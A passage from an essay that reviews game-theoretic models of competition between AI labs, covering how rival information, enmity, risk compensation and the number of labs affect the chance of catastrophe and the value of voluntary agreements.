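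Both models also assume that labs have accurate information about their rivals, but the rumour that hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT was false. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar mistake in the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within a few years. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate news of such a wide gap might have calmed the race.

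### Rivals who can respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real labs can watch a rival slow down and then decide whether to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and care only about profit. In this model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

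If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, but holding back to let safety catch up is. In between, either pattern can last. Two selfish firms can therefore restrain each other without being friends, provided the danger is large and they know it. This is perhaps the best theoretical support for the softening claim, because the safety community has done much more to convince lab leaders of the danger than to make them like each other. Friendship could still help in the middle range, where a firm will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

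Fudenberg and Koh's practical conclusion about information is also nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Labs often keep their best models private for months. News of those models could support restraint, but only if it is reliable, and friends in another lab may be forbidden to share it.

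*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that rivals respond to each other. Participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Playing a simple game is different from running an AI company, but OpenAI's leaders also hurried when they thought a rival was about to overtake them.

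In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, the effect of being behind depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, the one behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, it cuts corners. In that case, unlike in the 2013 model, a narrow gap creates more shared risk than an exact tie.

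### Labs that differ in care

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and follow the same strategy. In practice, a lab often races because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose a lab has no enmity, but expects its own AI to be completely safe and its rival's to be safe only half the time. Winning is then worth 1 to it and losing is worth 0.5. It has as much to gain from winning as a lab with an enmity of 0.5 that expects both AIs to be completely safe.

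A lab can therefore wish its competitors well and still race them. Jacob Coxon described Anthropic's staff in similar terms when he resigned. Trust between labs has to include trust in each other's precautions, and shared safety policies might build that trust better than friendship does, if outsiders check that the labs follow them.

The model also assumes that all safety work puts a lab at a disadvantage. But even a selfish lab would have adopted training from human feedback, because it made models more useful. Enmity between labs and the number of labs don't matter much for work like this. The model fits precautions that use up a lab's time or computing power, such as a long delay before release.

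Even successful safety work may not make the world much safer, because competitors can respond by moving faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation, and found that it can weaken or even reverse the effect of making a risky technology safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives the example of a breakthrough that lets every company align many of its systems cheaply, but after which the systems they deploy are just as risky within a few years.

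Another weakness of the model is that it fixes the number of teams and assumes their capabilities are independent. People founded OpenAI and Anthropic because of what they knew about an existing lab. If Musk used what he heard at DeepMind's SpaceX meeting to help start OpenAI, information increased the number of teams, which cannot happen in the model. Anthropic's founders brought their skill from OpenAI, so the two labs were likely to be close in capability and to know it. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win. But they warned that anyone who divided a team for this reason would need to stop the two halves from remembering each other's capabilities.

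Common origins may also have made the labs' technology more alike. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that an advantage from being first can make firms release AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technology is more similar. They also found that firms may wait too long to release, hoping to learn from a rival's experiment. Google learned from ChatGPT that the public would tolerate made-up answers, although it had not planned the experiment.

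### What a third lab costs in newer models

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how the number of competing labs affects the chance of catastrophe and the time between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three labs race through this period in 18 months, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two labs, the period lasts about 28 months and the chance is 53%. With four or five, it lasts under 15 months and the chance is 81%. The 75% is illustrative, so the comparison between two labs and three is more useful than any single figure.

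A lab races in this model because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and because it counts only its own share of the danger it adds. If a head start were worth half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three labs would be 49%, slightly lower than with two labs under the original conditions. So the harm from a third lab can be offset here too, but by making victory less valuable. As long as customers and investors still reward whoever is ahead, friendship between executives does not obviously make victory less valuable.

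Restraint by one lab helps much less than a rule that covers all three. If one lab slows almost to a halt, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but if a rule holds all three to the same pace, it falls to 6%. Extra safety work does not replace slowing down either. When every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%.

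Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings about safety standards, but they did not promise to limit their speed. In Gan's model, the audits can lower the risk but leave each lab with the same reason to hurry.

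In Gan's model, full and immediate publication of every lab's discoveries would remove the race entirely, because no lab could get ahead. This gives OpenAI's original promise of openness only limited support, because Gan assumes that all labs take the same precautions and leaves out foreign rivals. The result therefore does not address Scott Alexander's 2015 objection that a careless developer would use what careful ones published.

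Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about the influence of one careful lab. They agree that more firms make development faster and less safe, and find that once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan, however, found that rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and otherwise speed up.

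Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that an extra developer can sometimes make the race safer, if it is a public project that puts safety before speed. Anthropic's early supporters hoped for something similar from a private company. But a government can pay for a project that never wins, while Anthropic needed investors and customers. Its promise to pause might have made its caution convincing, but it later dropped that promise.

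A leader can also give a competitor a reason to stay out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the competitor gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it. OpenAI's promise in its charter to step aside required more goodwill, since the leader owed OpenAI nothing in return.
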